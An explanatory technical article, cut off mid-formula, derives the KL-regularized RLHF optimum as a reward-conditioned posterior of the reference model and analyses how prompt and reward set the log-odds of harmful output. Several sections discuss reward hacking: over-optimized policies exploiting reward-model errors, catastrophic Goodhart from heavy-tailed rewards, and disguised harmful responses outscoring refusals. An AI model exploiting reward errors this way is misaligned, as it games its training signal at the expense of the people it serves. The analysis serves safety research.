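# The KL-regularized optimal policy as Bayesian conditioning of a reference model, and how it behaves under harmful prompts

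## Background: language models, rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people rate highly. Developers first build a reward, a numerical score that stands in for human judgement, and then adjust the model so that its responses score higher. Most versions also subtract a penalty for departing from a fixed earlier model, the reference model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The combined objective has an exact optimum, which is the reference distribution reweighted by reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this optimum as a prior belief updated on evidence.

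### A language model as a conditional distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write the probability of a response y after a prompt x as ρ(y|x) = ρ(xy)/ρ(x), which is the probability of the prompt followed by the response, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. To generate text, we fix the prompt and draw one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model can be seen as a policy, written π(y|x).

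The model has a single set of parameters but a separate distribution over responses for every prompt, and these distributions can differ greatly. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of a hidden instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, followed by a user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Without the instruction, pirate talk becomes very improbable, though no parameter has changed. Chat software joins the developer's instructions, all earlier turns and the latest question into one sequence of tokens, so "the prompt" here means everything that precedes the response. A sequence that opens like a hospital leaflet makes different continuations likely than one that opens like a quarrel on a web forum, because the training text contained both.

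### From raw text to a reward model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including unpleasant ones. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to predict the next token in examples of good responses. As Lambert explains, developers usually count only the response tokens in the error that training reduces, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early OpenAI project that fine-tuned its models on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries.

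Imitation of this kind can only improve a model so far, because some of the examples are mediocre and the training error penalizes an invented fact much as it does a harmless choice of synonym. The next stage therefore uses human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggle to rate text consistently on an absolute scale. People are better at choosing between candidates. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries and used them to fit a reward model, which is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for response y to prompt x.

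The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such scores to choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The first score minus the second is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks the first response. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently, minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences, so we cannot tell from comparisons between responses to the same prompt whether scores for one prompt are higher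 overall than scores for another.

The formula is an approximation that happens to work well, and errors in the data make the fitted scores less accurate still. For example, the scores can favor longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained hard on that reward would earn higher scores by writing longer summaries.

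### The penalized objective

In the last stage the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It generates a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable. Both OpenAI projects subtracted something from the score first:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

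Here π_ref is the reference model. A response that the policy produces far more readily than the reference does loses reward, and one that the policy has made rarer gains some. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of that ratio is exactly the KL divergence. What training maximizes is therefore, in the form that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as canonical,

the average, over training prompts x, of { the expected reward r(x,y) for y drawn from π(·|x), minus β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) }.

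The reference is most often the supervised fine-tuned model, though Lambert notes that some developers use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that fits the optimal policy for this same objective to preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's own outputs. They used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, so a rise of one standard deviation in average reward offsets the penalty for about 33 units of divergence. For news articles they used β = 0.1, so the same rise offsets the penalty for 10 units.

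For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum, over outcomes, of P's probability times log(P's probability / Q's probability). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that responses to some prompt fall into two classes, safe and harmful, that the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats.

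At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.007 units of reward. If the policy instead reverses the reference's proportions, with 0.1 on safe and 0.9 on harmful, the divergence rises to 1.76 nats, because most of the policy's probability is now where the reference put little. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.14 nats instead of 0.07, which is why KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. RLHF uses the order that weights by the policy's own probabilities, so the penalty is largest for text that the policy produces often and the reference would almost never produce.

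### Why developers use the penalty

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate. An average of scores can never exceed the highest score, so expected reward is greatest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the top. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search worked well, because the objective does not reward variety.

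Experiments show the same thing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment with no penalty, two separate continuations of one story were identical gibberish containing "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". *SuperHF* (2023), which tests a related training method, compares two runs that differ only in the penalty. The run without it reached the highest rewards but produced nearly identical completions. The run with it had slightly lower rewards and kept almost all the variety of the original model. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries. With β at zero, the randomness of the model's output collapsed within about 40 training steps and accuracy levelled off. A very small penalty over the first 80 steps prevented the early collapse, and accuracy kept improving.

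Optimizing too heavily against a faulty reward can also make a policy's outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model with different values of β and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' ratings fell while the predicted ratings stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The reward model had not been fitted on summaries like this. A penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the policy closer to text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

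*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it only limits how far a bad reward can push the policy and does not correct the reward.

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, found that the penalty mostly hindered training, because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi among those whose developers have dropped it. These recipes rely largely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences. Where the reward comes from human preferences, most implementations still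 kept the penalty as of 2026. A policy trained with β = 0 has no reference in its objective, so conclusions about the penalized optimum do not carry over to it directly.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Reading the reference as a prior and the reward as evidence takes one piece of probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H|E) = P(E|H) · P(H)/P(E). Write the same formula for the alternative, not-H, and divide the first by the second. P(E) cancels, leaving

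P(H|E)/P(not-H|E) = [P(H)/P(not-H)] · [P(E|H)/P(E|not-H)].

The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio.

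Someone wakes up in a town where it rains on one night in five and sees that the street is wet. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, a log-odds of −1.39. Suppose the street is wet after 95% of rainy nights and, because of street cleaning, after 10% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5, and its logarithm is 2.25. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives 0.86, a probability of 70%, so rain is now more likely than not. In a desert town where it rains on one night in a hundred, a wet street also adds 2.25, but the prior log-odds are −4.60. The sum is −2.34, and the probability of rain is only 9%.

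### The reference in a harmful context

The penalty compares the policy with the reference after the same prompt. In most contexts this is a safeguard, since a fine-tuned model mostly writes fluent and acceptable text. But the divergence contains no term for whether a text is acceptable. For example, during the work of Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the model near natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in coherent prose, even after innocent prompts.

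The reference model can also be a source of harm. Korbak and colleagues note that language models reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty of their training text, and which of these appears depends on the prompt. A harmful context is a prompt, conversation or half-written response after which the reference is more likely to produce a harmful continuation than a safe one. If we swap the reference's probabilities in the earlier example, so that it gives 0.1 to a safe response and 0.9 to a harmful one, a policy that is safe 99% of the time has a KL divergence of 2.22 nats from the reference instead of 0.07. The penalty for the same good behaviour is then about 31 times as large. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to what the reference would produce in the same context, it now pulls the policy towards harmful responses. A reward strong enough to make harm rare after ordinary prompts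 may not be enough here.

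## The optimal policy and its reading as a posterior

The penalized objective is an average over training prompts. If we could choose the policy's distribution at each prompt independently, we would maximize the average by maximizing the objective at every prompt, so we can solve the problem one prompt at a time. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and may not reach this solution, but it is still the target of training.

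### Deriving the optimum

At a single prompt x the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The trick is to merge the two sums. Since r(x,y) equals β log exp(r(x,y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log{ π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }.

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It is not one yet, because its values need not add up to one. Their sum is the normalizer,

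Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace the square brackets with Z(x) π*(y|x). The policy's probabilities add up to one, so log Z(x) comes out of the sum whole, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the highest achievable value is β log Z(x).

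KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. To prove this, note that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(y)/P(y) and averaging over P gives −KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ Σ Q(y) − 1 ≤ 0, where the sum covers the outcomes that P can produce. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that the optimum can be derived from this fact and some rearrangement, without calculus.

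Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, also derives the optimal policy with calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the optimum, the net reward r(x,y) − β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is the reward minus the penalty from the previous section, is the same for every response. If one response had a higher net reward than another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective, so the policy would not be optimal.

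The identity also gives the gap between any policy's score and the best score. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that this gap is exactly the KL coefficient times KL(π ‖ π*). Maximizing the objective is therefore equivalent to minimizing divergence from the tilted distribution π*, even though the penalty in the objective is on divergence from the reference.

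### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference model mostly produces the one with the lowest reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
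| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the reward tilt multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products add up to Z = 1.22, and dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and Z is 35.6. With the same rewards, A goes from the most likely of the three at β = 1 to the least likely at β = 0.25.

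These distributions score higher on the objective than the obvious alternatives. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference is ln 100 = 4.61 nats, so its objective at β = 1 is −2.61. The unchanged reference scores 0.11 and the optimum scores 0.20. At β = 0.25, always answering C scores 0.85, while the optimum, which keeps some probability on A and B, scores 0.89.

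Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change the probabilities in the table, since every product and Z would scale by the same factor. Comparisons between responses to one prompt cannot determine this constant, so it helps that the probabilities don't depend on it.

### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

The exponential form, known in physics as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is much older than language models. In control theory, as Dymetman recounts, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently found it for problems in which the cost of control is a KL divergence, and Ziebart derived the special case of a uniform reference in 2010. Researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) connects the result to "control as inference", a framework that treats choosing actions as inferring what an agent probably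 did, given that it acted optimally.

Korbak and colleagues apply this framework to fine-tuning. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over responses before anyone has considered the reward. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence. Multiplying one by the other and normalizing, as Bayes' rule requires, gives π*, which is therefore a posterior. The correspondence is easiest to see in the ratio between two responses, where Z(x) cancels:

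π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β).

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, with a log-likelihood ratio equal to the difference in reward divided by β. In the example, the prior log-odds of C over A are −4.50. At β = 1 the reward difference adds 2 nats, so A remains more probable than C. At β = 0.25 it adds 8 nats, which makes C more probable.

Training then becomes variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the network can represent, and the identity above shows that maximizing the penalized objective performs this search. Statisticians call such an objective an evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds β log Z(x) and equals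 it only at the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues see the main advantage of this view as separating modelling, which is deciding what distribution the model should have, from inference, which is finding a way to sample from that distribution or one close to it. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Let b(y) be 1 if response y contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one (the paper prints the two cases the wrong way round). The target distribution is π_ref(y|x) b(y)/Z(x). If the reference model curses in 5% of its responses to x, Z(x) is 0.95, cursing responses get probability zero, and every clean response becomes about 5% more likely. The clean responses keep their relative probabilities, so the system loses no variety among them.

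This definition doesn't specify how to produce the text. A developer could generate responses from the reference and throw away the ones with curse words, or train a network to imitate what remains. For a target with exponentiated reward, reinforcement learning with the KL penalty is one of several methods. Fan shows that supervised fine-tuning on the reference's own samples, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), approaches the same distribution. This fine-tuning minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), the reverse of the order used in reinforcement learning, but the order matters only when the network cannot represent π* exactly.

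The separation also helps diagnose why a trained model behaves badly. Either the target was wrong or the training failed to approximate a good target, and the two problems need different fixes. A wrong target is a particular concern in harmful contexts, because a policy can match π* perfectly and still be harmful if π* is harmful.

### Conditioning on success

Calling exp(r/β) "evidence" sounds like a metaphor, since it is not obviously the probability of anything. If the reward has a maximum, though, we can make the conditioning literal. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues define an event that represents optimality and give it probability exp(r), on the assumption that rewards are never positive. Subtracting the highest reward r_max(x) makes any reward with a maximum meet this assumption, and it does not change the optimum. Imagine, then, that each response either succeeds or fails, with

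P(success | x,y) = exp([r(x,y) − r_max(x)]/β).

The best response always succeeds, and the others succeed less often the further their reward lies below the maximum. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, success) = π_ref(y|x) · P(success | x,y) / P(success | x).

The factor exp(−r_max(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves π*(y|x). The optimal policy is therefore exactly the reference model conditioned on success.

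Anyone who has the reference model and the reward can therefore sample from the optimal policy without training, by rejection sampling. They draw a response from the reference, accept it with its probability of success, and otherwise discard it and draw again. In the example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities for A, B and C are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. In 1,000 draws, about 900 responses are A, 90 are B and 10 are C. About 122 of the A's, 33 of the B's and all of the C's are accepted. These 165 responses are 74% A, 20% B and 6% C, as in the table.

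The overall acceptance rate is Z(x) exp(−r_max(x)/β), or 16.5% here, so one accepted response takes about six draws. At β = 0.25 the rate falls to 1.2%, or about 84 draws. As β shrinks further, the rate approaches 1%, the probability that the reference produces the best response. With real text, the best response may be so improbable that sampling it would take impractically long, which is one reason to train a network instead. Sampling is still a useful way to think about the optimum, because every response it produces comes from the reference, and the reward only determines how often each one is kept.

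### A likelihood that someone chose

In the wet street example, the probability that the street is wet after a rainy night is a fact about the town that anyone can estimate by looking. Nobody observes the success event, however, and its probabilities follow from a decision to exponentiate the reward. Fan therefore calls the optimum a "generalized Bayes update" and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood but doesn't determine which likelihood a given reward corresponds to, so other choices of likelihood would be just as Bayesian. We could condition the reference on a reward of at least 1, which in the example rules out A and gives B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1. The exponential version at β = 0.25 ranks C above B. *BRAIn* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to define a reward-conditioned posterior, which includes DPO's target as a special case.

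In some cases, this choice of likelihood has a natural justification. If r(x,y) is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive, as in an example from Korbak and colleagues, then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimal policy at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on the response being inoffensive. A reward fitted to comparisons is less directly connected to probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that a judge prefers one to the other, so at β = 1 their likelihood ratio equals the judge's odds. If one response's reward is one point higher, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of that response relative to the other by about 2.72.

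At β = 0.25 the same lead multiplies the odds by 54.6, which is 2.72 to the fourth power. The success event is now passing four independent tests, each with the success probabilities for β = 1. In general, the tilt applies the evidence 1/β times, or about 33 times at the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries.

A Bayesian may count evidence repeatedly only if it arrived repeatedly. Developers, however, choose β for how well the resulting model works, and a small β can make the policy nearly deterministic even where the judges' preference is mild. The posterior is therefore the distribution that follows from treating the reward as evidence and deciding how much weight to give it, not what a rational observer of the comparisons would believe.

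### What the tilt can and cannot change

Because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, the optimum at any β above zero gives positive probability to every response the reference could produce, and zero to all others. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that if the reward stays between −B and B, the optimum's probability for any response lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β) times the reference's probability. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example gives B = 1. At β = 0.25, no response can fall below 1/2,981 of its reference probability, and response A falls only to about 1/36.

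If the reference model can produce a harmful response, the reward tilt thus makes that response less likely but doesn't rule it out. Only a reward of minus infinity does that, as in the ban on curse words.

The same limit applies to good responses, but it matters less because a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability. Almost any text is therefore possible, and the tilt can make very rare text common. Suppose the reference writes a correct proof once in 10¹² attempts and all its other attempts earn the same lower reward. For the optimum to write the correct proof half the time, the proof's reward must exceed the others' by β · ln(10¹²), or 27.6β. At β = 0.1, that is less than three points. Other responses would need the same lead over a harmful response to reduce its probability from near certainty to one in 10¹². At the same β, a one-point lead would divide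 the harmful response's odds by at most about 22,000.

### When no optimum exists

The derivation divides by Z(x), so Z(x) must be finite. Dymetman shows that it is enough for the number of possible responses to be finite or for the reward to have an upper bound. Without either condition, the sum can diverge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards for which this happens. They call a reward heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above s, under the reference, shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ts) with t > 0. For such a reward, Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite however large β is, so the objective has no maximum and there is no posterior.

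The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose that the reference's responses score above s with probability s⁻³ for every s above 1, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of those responses to one in a hundred gains about 15 points of expected reward, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Scores above one million occur in one of every 10¹⁸ reference responses. Raising their share to one in 100,000 gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By targeting even higher scores, a policy can achieve any gain in reward at an arbitrarily small divergence.

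If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, this policy gets a very high reward while its responses are no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A small KL divergence from the reference therefore does not show that a policy's reward is free of such errors.

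Real models avoid the strict form of the problem because their limited context length allows only finitely many responses, and Kwa and colleagues note that a reward over a finite set cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. But even when Z(x) is finite, a few extremely high scores could dominate the sum. To check whether they do, the researchers used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, so their tails were light. On random tokens, the evidence about the tails of Starling's scores was ambiguous.

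They also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Producing that string 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search could not cover every string, so worse ones may exist. An upper bound on the reward keeps Z(x) finite and supplies the maximum needed to define the success event.

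### Does the Bayesian reading explain anything?

The formula for π* is a theorem, and someone who finds the Bayesian language unhelpful can still use the formula. The dispute is over whether developers should want the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading explains why RLHF succeeds. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning collapses to a narrow set of outputs. Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those with the penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. This evidence supports using some varied target distribution, but it is weaker support for the KL-regularized target in particular, since Generative Distributional Control fits a somewhat different one.

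Critics see the penalty as an optimization aid. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of forum comments, Korbak quotes one who says that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". The critic would rather design a reward that captures what people care about and optimize that. If one response is best, the critic argues, a good decision-maker gives it every time, and a developer who wants ten different answers can reward variety. In this view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Neither benefit requires the original distribution to be a sensible prior.

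Korbak replies that web text contains human knowledge and values, so it may already be close to what people want. The reward model then only has to correct that distribution and be accurate on text that resembles it. Since no reward model is perfect, Korbak argues that you "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly" and, as a Bayesian, also need a prior. Korbak concedes to the critics that if the goal is an agent that acts in the world, and training on text is only a step toward it, closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value.

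Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the reward. Where a program can check the answer, the case for a prior over answers is weak, and developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that regularization is returning for models that use tools, but that it now limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples. That distribution changes with the policy, so it cannot serve as a fixed prior, which fits the critics' account better. Korbak counters that early stopping and similar methods act as implicit KL penalties and still update a prior. This is loosely true, but many policies have the same divergence from the reference, only one of them has the highest expected reward, and a run that stops early is not guaranteed to reach it.

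Kang shows that learning from a fixed set of comparisons is much easier if only the best response matters. If that response leads the others by a clear margin, the expected loss from picking the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, whereas the known error bound for recovering the whole optimal distribution shrinks only in proportion to one over that number. A user who needs a single correct answer may therefore have little use for the posterior. But safety depends on the whole distribution, because a response that appears once in a thousand conversations can still do harm.

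Korbak and colleagues, who favor the Bayesian reading, acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it does not explain why expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The closed form partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilt raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. However, this relation connects the optimal policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training.

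If the posterior reading holds for a trained model, that model is a conditioned version of its reference model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text. Prompting conditions it on certain words having appeared, and they count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as another way to condition the same distribution. They are unsure whether this describes RLHF well in practice. It does at the exact optimum, where the prompt and the reward are both evidence that updates the same prior.

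## How the prompt and the reward combine

The optimal policy's log-odds of harm equal the reference model's log-odds of harm given the prompt plus a term from the reward. This follows from the policy's closed form.

### The log-odds of harm

Sort all possible responses to a prompt x into harmful ones and safe ones. The reference log-odds L(x) are the natural logarithm of the reference's total probability for harmful responses divided by its total for safe ones, so L(x) is positive where harm is the likelier outcome. To get the same quantity for the optimal policy, we first add up π*(y|x) over the harmful responses:

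π*(harmful|x) = π_ref(harmful|x) · E_ref[exp(r/β) | harmful, x] / Z(x).

Here E_ref[exp(r/β) | harmful, x] is the average of the reward tilt over harmful responses, in which each response counts in proportion to how often the reference writes it. The safe responses obey the same formula, with "safe" in place of "harmful". Dividing one by the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log[π*(harmful|x)/π*(safe|x)] = L(x) − T(x),

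where

T(x) = log E_ref[exp(r/β) | safe, x] − log E_ref[exp(r/β) | harmful, x].

The reward shift T(x) is the number of nats by which the reward lowers the log-odds of harm. If T(x) is negative, the reward makes harm more likely.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler odds form for two individual responses. The two averages enter the formula when responses are grouped into classes. The derivation doesn't depend on what "harmful" means, so it works for any division that puts each response in exactly one of two classes and gives both classes nonzero probability under the reference model. L and T both depend on how borderline responses are classified.

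### When rewards are constant within each class

If every safe response scores r_safe and every harmful one scores r_harm, then T(x) = (r_safe − r_harm)/β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) covers the case where a program gives valid outputs a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. The log-odds of a valid output then rise by exactly 1/β, whatever they were under the reference model.

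The optimal policy's share of valid outputs depends on the reference model's share. At β = 0.5 the log-odds rise by 2 nats, which takes a share of 10% to 45%, 50% to 88%, and 90% to 98.5%. By Dymetman's calculation, a developer who wants 90% valid outputs needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. With a single β for all prompts, the reward can raise the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt and still leave very different shares of valid outputs.

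### When rewards vary within a class

When rewards vary within a class, T differs from the gap between the average safe reward and the average harmful reward, divided by β, because exponentiating gives the highest scores most of the weight. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the logarithm of summed exponentials as a soft maximum, which approaches the largest value when the values are large.

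Suppose that all safe responses to a prompt are bland refusals that score 0.5. Of the harmful responses, 90% are blatant and score −2, while 10% are well disguised and score 1. The average harmful score is −1.7, so the safe responses lead by 2.2 points. At β = 1, T is 1.43 nats. At β = 0.25, T is only 0.30, although the average gap would suggest 8.8. At β = 0.1, T is −2.70, so the optimal policy is more harmful than the reference. A developer who lowers β this far to give the reward more influence makes harm more common, because the disguised responses outscore the refusals and gain probability relative to them. The reward model's worst mistakes on harmful text can therefore matter more than its average accuracy.

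The prompt also affects T through the mix of responses within each class. If another prompt has the same three scores but half of its harmful responses are disguised, T at β = 1 falls from 1.43 to 0.14, even though the reward for each response is the same.

### A bound on the reward shift

An average of exp(r/β) lies between the smallest and the largest value that goes into it. Its logarithm therefore lies between r_min(x)/β and r_max(x)/β, the lowest and highest rewards at that prompt divided by β. T(x) is the difference between two such logarithms, so

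|T(x)| ≤ [r_max(x) − r_min(x)]/β.

T reaches this limit only if every safe response gets the highest reward and every harmful response the lowest. In the example with disguised responses, rewards span 3 points, so at β = 0.1 the limit is a shift of 30 nats towards safety, but the actual shift is 2.7 nats towards harm.

Kang showed that a reward between −B and B can change any response's probability by a factor of at most exp(2B/β). Applying this bound separately to the harmful and safe classes would allow the log-odds between them to move by as much as 4B/β. The true limit is 2B/β, because both classes share the same Z(x), which cancels in the odds.

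The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a score from 0 to 100 with β = 10 gives the same policy as the same score divided by 100 with β = 0.1.

### Why prompt-only terms cancel

Suppose a developer who worries about questions on poisons subtracts ten points from the score of every response to them, refusals and recipes alike. Both averages in T(x) are multiplied by exp(−10/β), which cancels, so the optimal policy does not change. To make harm rarer, the developer has to lower the scores of harmful responses relative to those of safe ones.

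Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy. DPO depends on this cancellation. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and Z(x) is expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) drops out and DPO never has to compute it.

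A high Z(x) does not show that the reference's responses to x are good, because the reward model may simply give high scores to every response to that prompt. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the matching quantity is the probability of the data under a model, which statisticians use to compare models. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that this comparison loses its meaning when a chosen loss replaces the likelihood, because adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data rescales the normalizer without changing the update. The same argument applies here if we treat the prompt as the data and the negative reward as the loss. For example, subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward would set the normalizer to 1 at every prompt without changing the policy.

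Some training algorithms rescale rewards prompt by prompt, and not all of that cancels. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the optimum, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the gaps between responses. For rewards of 0 and 1, the analysis of Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a shift in the log-odds of success of

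1/(β√(p(1−p) + ε)),

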